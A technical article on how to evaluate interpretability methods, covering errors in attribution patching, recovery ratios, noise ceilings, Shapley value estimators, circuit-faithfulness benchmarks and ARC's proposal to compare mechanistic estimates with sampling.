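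The score also depends on whether estimates are averaged before or after the error is calculated. If an estimate is 0.3 too high on one input and 0.3 too low on another, the mean absolute error is 0.3, but the error in the component's average effect is 0. In tests where language models completed factual sentences, Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching's errors mostly had the same sign and so didn't cancel. A correction learned from other prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. On a different task, identifying who received an object in a sentence, the same type of correction increased the error by 52% in one of the two models they tested.

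### When the recovery ratio breaks down

Barez and colleagues' third formula, counterfactual effect recovery, starts from two inputs that produce different behaviour. The researcher copies the activations of S from input x₂ into a run on input x₁ and asks what fraction of the difference this reproduces:

recovery = average, over pairs, of [M(x₁ with S from x₂) − M(x₁)] / [M(x₂) − M(x₁)].

If M is 1 on x₁, 3 on x₂ and 2.5 after the copy, recovery is (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.75. The ratio becomes unreliable when M is nearly the same on both inputs. If M were 1.00 on x₁ and 1.02 on x₂, a change of −1 after the copy would give a recovery of −50. Averaging that with nine pairs at 0.75 would give −4.3.

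Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, met this problem when they looked for the part of a small language model that answers a single multiple-choice question. Here M is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. They ran the model on the question and on a corrupted version without the key information, and then ran only the candidate circuit. They proposed a bounded score, which is equivalent to

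bounded score = 1 − |1 − recovery|, or 0 if that is negative.

Asiaee uses a simpler fix that sets ratios above 1 to 1 and ratios below 0 to 0. The second-to-last column shows the results for Wu and Barez's three examples.

| Question | M, full model | M, corrupted question | M, circuit | Recovery | Clipped | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 1 | 0 |
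| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 | 0 |

The two repairs give question 1 opposite scores. Clipping treats too much recovery as complete success, while the bounded score penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting the full model. The bounded score is better when the aim is to reproduce what the model does, but it still divides by the same small difference. The circuit scores 0 on both questions 1 and 3, although it misses the full model's value by 0.14 on question 1 and by 1.09 on question 3. Reporting the raw differences beside the ratio would show that the misses differ in size.

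### Five dimensions of evaluation

These formulas belong to a wider framework in which Barez and colleagues propose to judge interpretability methods on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores reflect the effects of interventions? | Scores with measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the chosen components account for? | Reconstructed activations with the originals, and the resulting performance |
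| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings or wordings? | Repeated results with each other |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The model's performance with and without interventions |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people predict or repair the model? | People's success with and without explanations |

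Only attribution faithfulness tests importance scores against a measured quantity, but its recovery formula doesn't contain a(S, x), so it measures an effect without checking any estimate of it. Completeness includes one comparison of an estimate with a measured value, the share of variance that reconstructed activations fail to explain, but this tests estimates of the activations rather than of their importance. A stable estimate can still be inaccurate. In the earlier example, gradient times input returned 3 on every run, although the removal effect was 2.

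Ranking methods by the size of the effects they produce is different from scoring them against a reference value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that it favours whichever method searches for the largest effect. The paper recommends patching the model's whole internal state as a comparison, to see how much of the effect the network itself produces.

### Noise in the reference value

Some reference values, such as those from retraining, vary from run to run. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest being noise. If the noise is independent of the estimates,

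expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability.

If the reference values have a reliability of 0.64, the expected correlation for a perfect method is only √0.64 = 0.8. Neuroscientists call this limit a noise ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that even the true model of the data would score below 1, and that researchers cannot use data of that quality to reject a model that scores close to the ceiling.

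Repeating each measurement raises the limit. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

expected correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R),

where ρ is the correlation without noise, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real differences, and R is the number of repeats. A reliability of 0.64 with one run means that λ is 0.5625. Averaging four runs would raise the reliability to 0.88 and the limit to 0.94. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models by retraining them thousands of times on random subsets of their data, and their estimates imply the following limits for a perfect method.

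| Training data | λ | Limit, one run | Limit, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (articles) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.7 from five runs is therefore close to the best possible on CIFAR-10 and well short of it on QNLI. Dividing the score by each dataset's limit gives corrected correlations of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on QNLI. Researchers need at least two runs per item to make this correction, because they estimate the noise from the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that correcting scores from two runs removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging twenty runs.

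With a fixed total number of runs, repeating each item more often leaves fewer items to correlate, which introduces a separate bias. When the items are a random sample, their rank correlation tends to be closer to zero than the true value. For normally distributed data with a true rank correlation of 0.8, a sample of four items gives 0.68 on average, and one of 100 gives 0.79.

Independent noise in the reference value adds its variance to every method's expected mean squared error, so a perfect method no longer scores 0, but the expected gaps between methods stay the same. If a method and the reference share noise, for example because they use the same random seed, they can agree for reasons unrelated to the target.

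Replacing one activation on one input involves no random sampling, but rounding still limits the precision of the result. When Zhang and colleagues rescored their Gemma-2-9B estimates at higher numerical precision, the improvement fell from 17% to 26% down to 10% to 23%.

### Error at a fixed compute budget

A fair comparison of sampling-based methods uses the same compute budget for each. *ShaplEIG* (2026), for example, compares Shapley value estimators using the same number of model evaluations. The resulting ranking may hold only at that budget. In tests by *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), LeverageSHAP had a relative mean squared error of 0.15 and RegressionMSR had 0.35. With four times the budget, RegressionMSR had the lower error, at 0.0048 compared with 0.0062 for LeverageSHAP. Plotting each method's error against budget shows where the ranking changes.

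Some papers summarise results across many budgets and datasets by average rank. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports an average rank of 1.4 for its own method among seven estimators at 256 evaluations, compared with 2.6 for the next best. Ranks can be averaged across problems with different error scales, but they don't show whether the top method's error was 1% or 90% lower than the next best.

The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in evaluations or in time. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) found that modelling how features interact cut the error at least sixfold with 10,000 evaluations, but the extra modelling took time. A minute of extra modelling would be most of the running time if each evaluation took a millisecond (ten seconds in total), but less than 1% if each took a second (almost three hours in total).

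Scoring methods by how long they take to reach a required accuracy can again change which one does best. Zhang and colleagues set a target of 1% relative error on three tasks for Gemma-2-9B. Compared with exact measurement of the largest estimates, their correction reached the target 7.9 times faster on one task and took about three times as long on another. It missed the target on the third.

### Baselines and confidence intervals

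Measuring only the largest estimates exactly is a simple baseline that needs no new theory, and it beat the learned corrections in several of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Other useful baselines are returning zero everywhere and choosing components at random. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits scored better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Random selection was much harder to beat in Wu and Barez's test on astronomy questions. A standard method did better only once it included about 26% of the model's connections, which its recovery score alone would not have shown.

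A small lead over a baseline may also come from a lucky choice of test inputs. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound guarantees a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 after 738 independent runs, but ±0.01 takes more than 18,000. Intervals can be much narrower when the scores vary little. Asiaee compared five circuits in GPT-2 whose average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 after 2,000 runs. Intervals based only on the number of runs were about ±0.07, too wide to separate any of the circuits. Intervals that also used the variance were about ±0.005, narrow enough to separate the lowest circuit from the highest but not the top two, which averaged 0.971 and 0.972. Both of Asiaee's interval types, unlike ordinary ones, stay valid when a researcher keeps checking the results and stops once they look good.

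When two methods are tested on the same inputs and interventions, an interval for the difference between their scores is better than a separate interval for each, because variation that affects both cancels. The bootstrap, another common technique, recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses it for the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining. The resampling has to match the claim, so a claim about new prompts requires resampling prompts, however many components each prompt provides.

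Researchers who search through many candidates need wider confidence intervals. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. If none affected a behaviour and each had its own 95% interval, about seven of the intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The simplest remedy Asiaee lists is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, which here gives 99.97% intervals.

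## Tests that calculate the quantity directly

Calculating removal effects and Shapley values directly only requires running the model with some of its parts replaced, so the main obstacle is the number of runs. A language model has many thousands of components to patch, and researchers usually want results for many prompts. They can estimate both quantities with less compute, and can check the estimates against exact values when the problem is small enough.

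### The Shapley formula and its cost

Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S keep their own values and all the others take their substitute values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum, over every set S without i, of w(S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

where |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The weight w(S) is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula is the average over orders with identical terms grouped together.

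An exact calculation requires evaluating v on all 2ᵈ sets of the d features. At a millisecond per evaluation, 10 features (1,024 sets) take a second, 20 (about a million sets) take 17 minutes and 30 take 12 days.

Some models allow exact calculation without enumeration. The TreeSHAP algorithm does this for decision trees, and *QuadraSHAP* does it for models built from products. Suppose one feature doubles the output when present and another triples it, so the four possible outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The first feature adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. *QuadraSHAP* gets the same answer by including the other feature with probability t. The first feature then adds 1 + 2t on average, and averaging this over all t from 0 to 1 gives 2. With d features, the amount added is a polynomial in t, and evaluating it at d/2 well-chosen points (rounded up) gives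 the exact average over t. For a survival model with 396,065 features, this took about five minutes per prediction.

Another way to save computation is to remove each part once and treat the effects as approximate Shapley values. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, tested this in a simulation of three actions that affect an outcome, with known results for all eight combinations. They compared each action's estimated share of the total effect with its true share. The mean absolute error was 0.173 with one-at-a-time effects and 0.107 with estimates that used every combination. The two procedures did equally well when the actions didn't interact, and the difference in error widened to 0.091 when interactions were strong.

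### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature at its substitute value, and restore the features one at a time in that order, running the model after each step.
3. Credit each feature with the change in output when it returns.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

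The function x₁ + 6x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a substitute value of 0 for each feature, has Shapley values (1, 3, 3), because x₂ and x₃ split the 6 that they produce together. Changing the features from 0 to 1 in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 7, so the credits are (1, 0, 6). Any order with x₃ before x₂ gives (1, 6, 0). The average over random orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values, but each evaluation of the function helps to estimate the values of at most two features, the one just changed and the one changed next.

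KernelSHAP makes every evaluation count towards every feature. It fits a linear model that predicts v(S) by starting from the output with no features present and adding one coefficient for each feature in S. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, provided that the fit covers all sets, matches the outputs for the empty and full sets exactly, and gives each set of size s the weight

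1 / [s × (d − s) × the number of sets of size s].

With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. In practice, KernelSHAP runs the model on the empty and full sets, which fixes the sum of the coefficients. It then samples other sets, favouring very small and very large ones, and solves the regression on that sample.

In the example, the coefficients must sum to 7 and all the weights are equal. If the sample contains only the sets {x₁}, with an output of 1, and {x₂}, with an output of 0, the fit is (1, 0, 6), which is wrong. Adding the complements of these sets corrects it. The output for {x₂, x₃} is 6, which again implies a coefficient of 1 for x₁. The output for {x₁, x₃} is 1, which implies a coefficient of 6 for x₂, whereas {x₂} alone implied 0. Least squares averages these two values to 3, which leaves 3 for x₃, so the fit is (1, 3, 3), the correct answer.

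This trick, called paired sampling, was popular for years before *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gave a general explanation for it. In the Shapley formula, the outputs for a set and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference between the two outputs matters. Pairing measures only that difference. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that, given enough pairs, pairing makes KernelSHAP exact when features interact at most two at a time. It isn't guaranteed to help in general, because it halves the number of independent observations.

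KernelSHAP is biased when it uses a sample of the sets, but the error disappears as the sample approaches all of them. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which the more complicated parts of its error become small. A number of evaluations proportional to d log⁴ d is enough for KernelSHAP, and d log² d is enough for LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws all set sizes equally often. Both grow far more slowly than 2ᵈ, the number of possible sets.

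### Error for a given number of evaluations

With ten features, one draw of paired permutation sampling takes 20 evaluations, while one draw of paired KernelSHAP takes two. *Shapley Values* (2025) found that the permutation estimates varied much less for the same number of draws, but it recommends KernelSHAP when evaluations take up most of the computation. Without pairing, KernelSHAP had a lower mean squared error than permutation sampling on 10 of the 14 test problems in *PolySHAP* (2026). The exceptions included problems with 60 and 79 features.

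Newer estimators replace KernelSHAP's linear model with a more flexible one. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, first fit a tree-based model to the sampled outputs and calculate its Shapley values exactly. They then use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of whatever the trees failed to fit, and add these as a correction. The two sets of values can be added because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' Shapley values. Without the correction, errors from the tree model would remain no matter how many evaluations one used.

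On eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.00148 for permutation sampling, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP, 0.00046 for LeverageSHAP and 0.00014 for the new method, Tree MSR. The errors varied a lot between datasets. About half of the average for permutation sampling comes from the bike-sharing dataset. On breast cancer data, permutation sampling had less than half the error of KernelSHAP, and on real estate data, LeverageSHAP had a lower error than Tree MSR.

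Witter and colleagues' method of obtaining reference values may also have favoured Tree MSR. Enumeration is impossible for datasets with 30 or more features, so for those they explained random forests, which have an exact algorithm. A tree-based approximation should suit a forest particularly well. However, Tree MSR also had the lowest error on three of the four smaller datasets, where they explained a neural network and computed the reference values by enumeration.

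*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* tested more methods with about 100 evaluations per feature. Its method, OddSHAP, uses trees to find important interactions, then fits a regression containing only the terms that can affect Shapley values. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of permutation sampling's error.

| Problem (number of features) | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP | FFD-RD |
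|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model (14) | 12 | 5 | 7 | 260 |
| Images, vision model (16) | 29 | 8 | 11 | 440 |
| Cancer, decision trees (30) | 29 | 270 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Crime, decision trees (101) | 28 | 21 | 5 | not run |

RegressionMSR is the general name for the method behind Tree MSR. It did best on the two neural networks but worse than permutation sampling on the cancer data. FFD-RD uses a fixed list of sets and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. That assumption nearly holds for many of the tree models, where the method is extremely accurate, but it fails for the neural networks. The best method for one type of model may therefore be a poor choice for another. For explaining neural networks, the first two rows deserve more weight. Their reference values came from running the model on all 16,384 or 65,536 sets.

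All these methods choose their sets without using the outputs so far. ShaplEIG instead picks the set whose output should most reduce its uncertainty about the Shapley values. This can direct more evaluations to the features that interact, but repeating the choice after every evaluation is slow. *ShapleyOG* matches ShaplEIG's accuracy and cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than non-adaptive methods when one evaluation took a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough.

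The choice of sets can also affect running time. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) gave several estimators 20,000 evaluations each and found that their running times differed substantially, partly because the time per evaluation depended on the size of the set.

### Why the substitute value must be the same

All of these comparisons require every estimator to use the same v(S). In the example x₁ + 6x₂x₃, changing the substitute value from 0 to 0.5 changes the Shapley values from (1, 3, 3) to (0.5, 2.25, 2.25). A method that calculated the second set perfectly would have a mean absolute error of 0.67 when scored against the first. Permutation sampling with 20 random orders and a substitute value of 0 would typically come closer, despite being noisier. Sarpong and Commey point out that common Shapley methods differ in their choice of v(S) as well as in their algorithms, so a test that runs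 each method with its usual settings can't separate the effects of the two.

Witter and colleagues avoided the problem by using a single baseline input for each prediction. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* also used a fixed baseline for images and text, but for tabular data it averaged over 50 background rows. Its reference values are exact for those 50 rows. A method run with a different 50 rows from the same dataset would estimate a slightly different quantity, and some of its measured error would come from the choice of rows.

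### From activation patching to attribution patching

For internal components, the removal effect comes from activation patching. Write h for a component's activation on a prompt, h̃ for its substitute and M for the measured output. In studies of language models, h̃ often comes from a second prompt that differs from the first in a controlled way, such as a swapped name. The effect is

M(h) − M(h̃).

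Attribution patching approximates this with the gradient. For a small change in the activation,

M(h̃) ≈ M(h) + (h̃ − h) · ∂M/∂h,

which rearranges to

M(h) − M(h̃) ≈ (h − h̃) · ∂M/∂h.

Running the model once on each prompt gives h and h̃ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Activation patching would take 14,336 runs for the neurons in a single layer of Gemma-2-9B. When h̃ is 0, the formula is gradient times input.

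The approximation can miss an effect completely. Suppose M(h) = min(h, 1), so the output stops rising once h reaches 1, and let h = 2 and h̃ = 0. The true effect is M(2) − M(0) = 1, but the gradient at h = 2 is 0, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 0. Using the gradient at h̃ instead, which is 1, would give an estimate of 2, which is too high by 1.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along the path from h̃ to h. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct effect. For a single component with everything else held fixed, adding up the slopes along the path always gives the total change. In practice, researchers sample the slope at a limited number of points, and each point takes another backward pass.

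The result also depends on whether other components move along the path. Suppose M = h₁h₂, both activations are 1, and both substitutes are 0. Patching h₁ alone lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. If h₂ stays at 1, the slope in h₁ is always 1 and integrated gradients returns 1. If both activations move from 0 to 1 together, the slope in h₁ rises from 0 to 1, so the estimate is its average, 0.5. Using more points along the path wouldn't change this, because moving both activations together gives h₁ only a share of their joint effect.

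This matters for EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024 to score the connections between components. Its usual version moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all the activations change together and a few passes cover every connection, which makes it fast. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which used EAP-IG in its experiments, describes it as a more accurate approximation to activation patching than the plain gradient. That can be true even though, as the product example shows, EAP-IG may not converge to the effect of patching one connection.

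### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues, who proposed a corrected method called AtP* in 2024, had already identified two causes of error. First, the activation and its substitute can lie in regions where the model responds differently, as in the example with min(h, 1). Second, effects through different routes can cancel. If a component raises the output by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4.9 through another, the total effect is 0.1, and a 2% error in estimating either one is about as large as the total.

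In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the curvature of the rest of the network's response to a patch, rather than the curvature of the patched component. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, which depends on the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. It requires a second backward pass for each component it corrects.

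For x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient estimate of the drop in output from removing x₁ is 3, but the true drop is 2. The curvature in x₁ is 2 and the distance is 1, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, and subtracting it from 3 gives exactly 2. The correction doesn't help with min(h, 1) at h = 2, because the function has no curvature there. Dividing the patch into five steps and applying the correction at each would give 0.8, because the slope is 1 at two of the five starting points (0.8 and 0.4).

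The next table comes from tests on attention heads, with activation patching as the reference. It shows the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
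| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

In the indirect-object task, the model must name the person who receives something. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. With ten backward passes per head each, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the largest models.

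They also write that the one-step correction reduces the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. Their main comparison covers 14 combinations of model and task, and only one shows a reduction that large: for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, the error falls from 7.4% to 0.6%. Apart from the failure on Pythia-410M, the other reductions range from about 5% to 62%.

With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge to the patching effect, yet the error on factual completion remained above 40% of the range. Pythia-410M shows a similar plateau on the indirect-object task, where the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.8% with about four times the compute. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the reference differ in some detail of the intervention. Testing the same heads with hundreds of points would help distinguish these explanations.

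Researchers don't have to correct every component. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with relative errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. One flagged head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

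Zhang and colleagues use the other approach described earlier, measuring some components exactly to find an error that the rest share. This works only if the measured components are representative. On the indirect-object task with Gemma-2-9B, they measured the components with the largest estimates and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error, which nearly doubled the overall error. Sampling across small and large estimates avoids this problem. It also lowered the error in a model with 32 billion parameters, where measuring about 1% of the neurons in each layer gave an error 14% to 18% lower than spending the same time on exact measurements alone.

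### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers often estimate these effects in order to choose the components of a circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, has a track that scores the resulting circuits. It uses four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
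- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states.
- Grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), split into an easy and a challenge set.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each is tested only on suitable tasks, so GPT-2 is tested only on the first task.

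A method gives every connection in the model a score, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the highest-scoring ones, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Outside the circuit, activations come from a counterfactual prompt with, for example, a different name. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m measures the model's preference for the correct answer over the counterfactual one, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. This is the recovery ratio in another form.

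Mueller and colleagues then plot f against circuit size and calculate two areas. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and f = 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits all had f = 1.3 because they left out components that hinder the right answer, the method would have a higher performance ratio than the full model but a distance of 0.3. The ratio is suited to finding components that help with a task, and the distance to explaining everything the model does on it.

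These are the distances for some of the methods. The last column is an average over all 11 combinations of model and task in the main results.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | n/a |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
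| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Mueller and colleagues rank the input version of EAP-IG first overall on both measures. Its average lead over plain attribution patching is small, and plain attribution patching did better on the ARC challenge set. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors in connected components instead of estimating effects, did much worse. Uniform gradient sampling, a method that learns which connections it can remove, was competitive where it fit in memory.

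Exact patching calculates the effect of every connection without approximation, so by definition it has no error in estimating single effects. It produced the best circuits on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it did worse than its approximations, with a distance of 0.49 compared with 0.01 to 0.16 for them. Part of the reason may be that the researchers ran it on fewer examples to save time. The other reason is that single effects don't determine what happens when many connections change at once. In the earlier example of two components that each copy the input, removing either one has an effect of exactly 0, so a ranking by exact effects would put both at the bottom, even though a circuit that leaves out both fails.

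A method can also be good at finding circuits but poor at estimating effects. GIM, a 2026 method by Edin and colleagues, modifies the gradient to improve faithfulness scores like those in the benchmark. Zhang and Wang found that its estimates for individual heads were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Their own correction, designed to estimate effects accurately, also improved the benchmark's circuit scores. More accurate estimates can therefore improve circuit scores, but a circuit score can't replace a measurement of effect-size error.

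### Choices that change a circuit's score

The two areas give large circuits most of the weight. Half of each area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the connections, and a tenth comes from circuits with less than 10%. A method that needs 10% of the connections to reproduce the behaviour, and recovers nothing with fewer, would have a distance of 0.074. Needing only 1% would lower the distance by less than 0.07, to 0.0065, even though a tenfold reduction makes a huge difference to someone who wants to read the circuit by hand.

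The size of a circuit also depends on how it is counted. The benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing connections, so a method that selects whole components reaches the size limit quickly. This probably explains much of the gap in the table between 0.38 and 0.08, which are both averages for the same gradient technique.

The substitute value matters as much here as it did for Shapley values, because it replaces the value of everything outside the circuit. Suppose m = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the circuit contains only h₁.

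| Substitutes for (h₁, h₂) | Empty circuit | Circuit with h₁ | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Averages (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Values from another prompt (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

On this input, h₂ happens to equal its average, so replacing it with the average changes nothing and the circuit looks perfect. When the replacement values come from another prompt, the same circuit accounts for half of the difference.

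Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the measured faithfulness of real circuits depends on this choice. Mueller and colleagues cite them for the related point that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to account for why the model prefers the correct name to a random name, which is easier than accounting for how the model produces the correct name at all.

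The choice of substitute can have a large effect on the benchmark's results. When attribution patching used averages to find a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the distance was 0.28, compared with 0.03 when it used counterfactual prompts. This isn't strong evidence that counterfactual prompts lead to truer circuits, because the benchmark also used them for scoring. On a small model with a planted circuit, averages did slightly better.

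Some instability remains even after researchers have fixed all these conventions. In *Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG's results vary with the prompts and the settings. A circuit found from one sample of prompts is therefore only one of the circuits the method could have produced. Repeating the search on resampled prompts would show which connections recur and give an interval for the circuit's score.

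The benchmark's main results give one distance per method and task, without such intervals. The multiple-choice task has only 260 examples, divided among training, validation and two test sets. There, plain attribution patching had a smaller distance than the input version of EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5 (0.08 versus 0.14) but a larger one on Gemma-2 (0.05 versus 0.02). With so few examples, either difference could be due to sampling error, and so could a lead of 0.01 in the overall average.

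## Tests that compare weight analysis with sampling

Removal effects and Shapley values describe the parts of a model. Other methods estimate a property of the whole model, such as its accuracy or its average output over a stated distribution of inputs. The usual way to estimate an average is to run the model on random inputs and average the results, which is called Monte Carlo sampling. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. In simple cases, such as the earlier function x₁² + x₁x₂, algebra gives the exact average without sampling.

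Sampling works worst for rare events. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too rare to appear in random tests still matters, because it can become much more common when the inputs change. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did much of the work in this section. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a failure that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the failure would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities with about three million runs and multiply them.

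### Explanations as estimates

ARC's *AlgZoo* proposes that explaining a trained model means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss. An estimate is mechanistic if it follows deductively from the model's structure instead of generalising from examples of its behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the term but illustrates it with a model that takes n binary inputs. Suppose a simple analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would return 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the 100 known outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If the model does always output 1, a mechanistic method can return the right answer only once it includes an explanation of why.

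ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations. One could be as long as the network's list of weights and written in a formal language that only an algorithm uses. ARC therefore describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". Explanations under this definition can still be tested. Researchers can run the model many times to get a reference value, then compare the estimate's mean squared error with that of sampling at the same compute budget.

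### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. In its first version, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that works for any weights, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must satisfy

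running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the model

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the model's output.

The right-hand sides are the cost and expected error of sampling with 1/ε² runs.

This version has a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the model's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and it is scored on its average error across contexts. A 100-bit context has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for the explanation to list an answer for each. Another version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation while the model trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the training compute. Without that requirement, a good explanation might exist but be impossible to find in practice.

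One of ARC's examples shows why the conjecture is plausible. A circuit has 100 binary inputs, but its output depends only on the first ten, which have 1,024 possible settings. The output happens to be 1 for about 49% of them, although a simple analysis would suggest 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. An explanation that identifies the ten relevant inputs lets an estimator check all 1,024 settings and compute the exact percentage.

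With time for only 512 runs, the estimator could check half of the settings and assume an average of 50% for the rest. If the outputs resemble coin tosses, its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's. This modest improvement is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It expects larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

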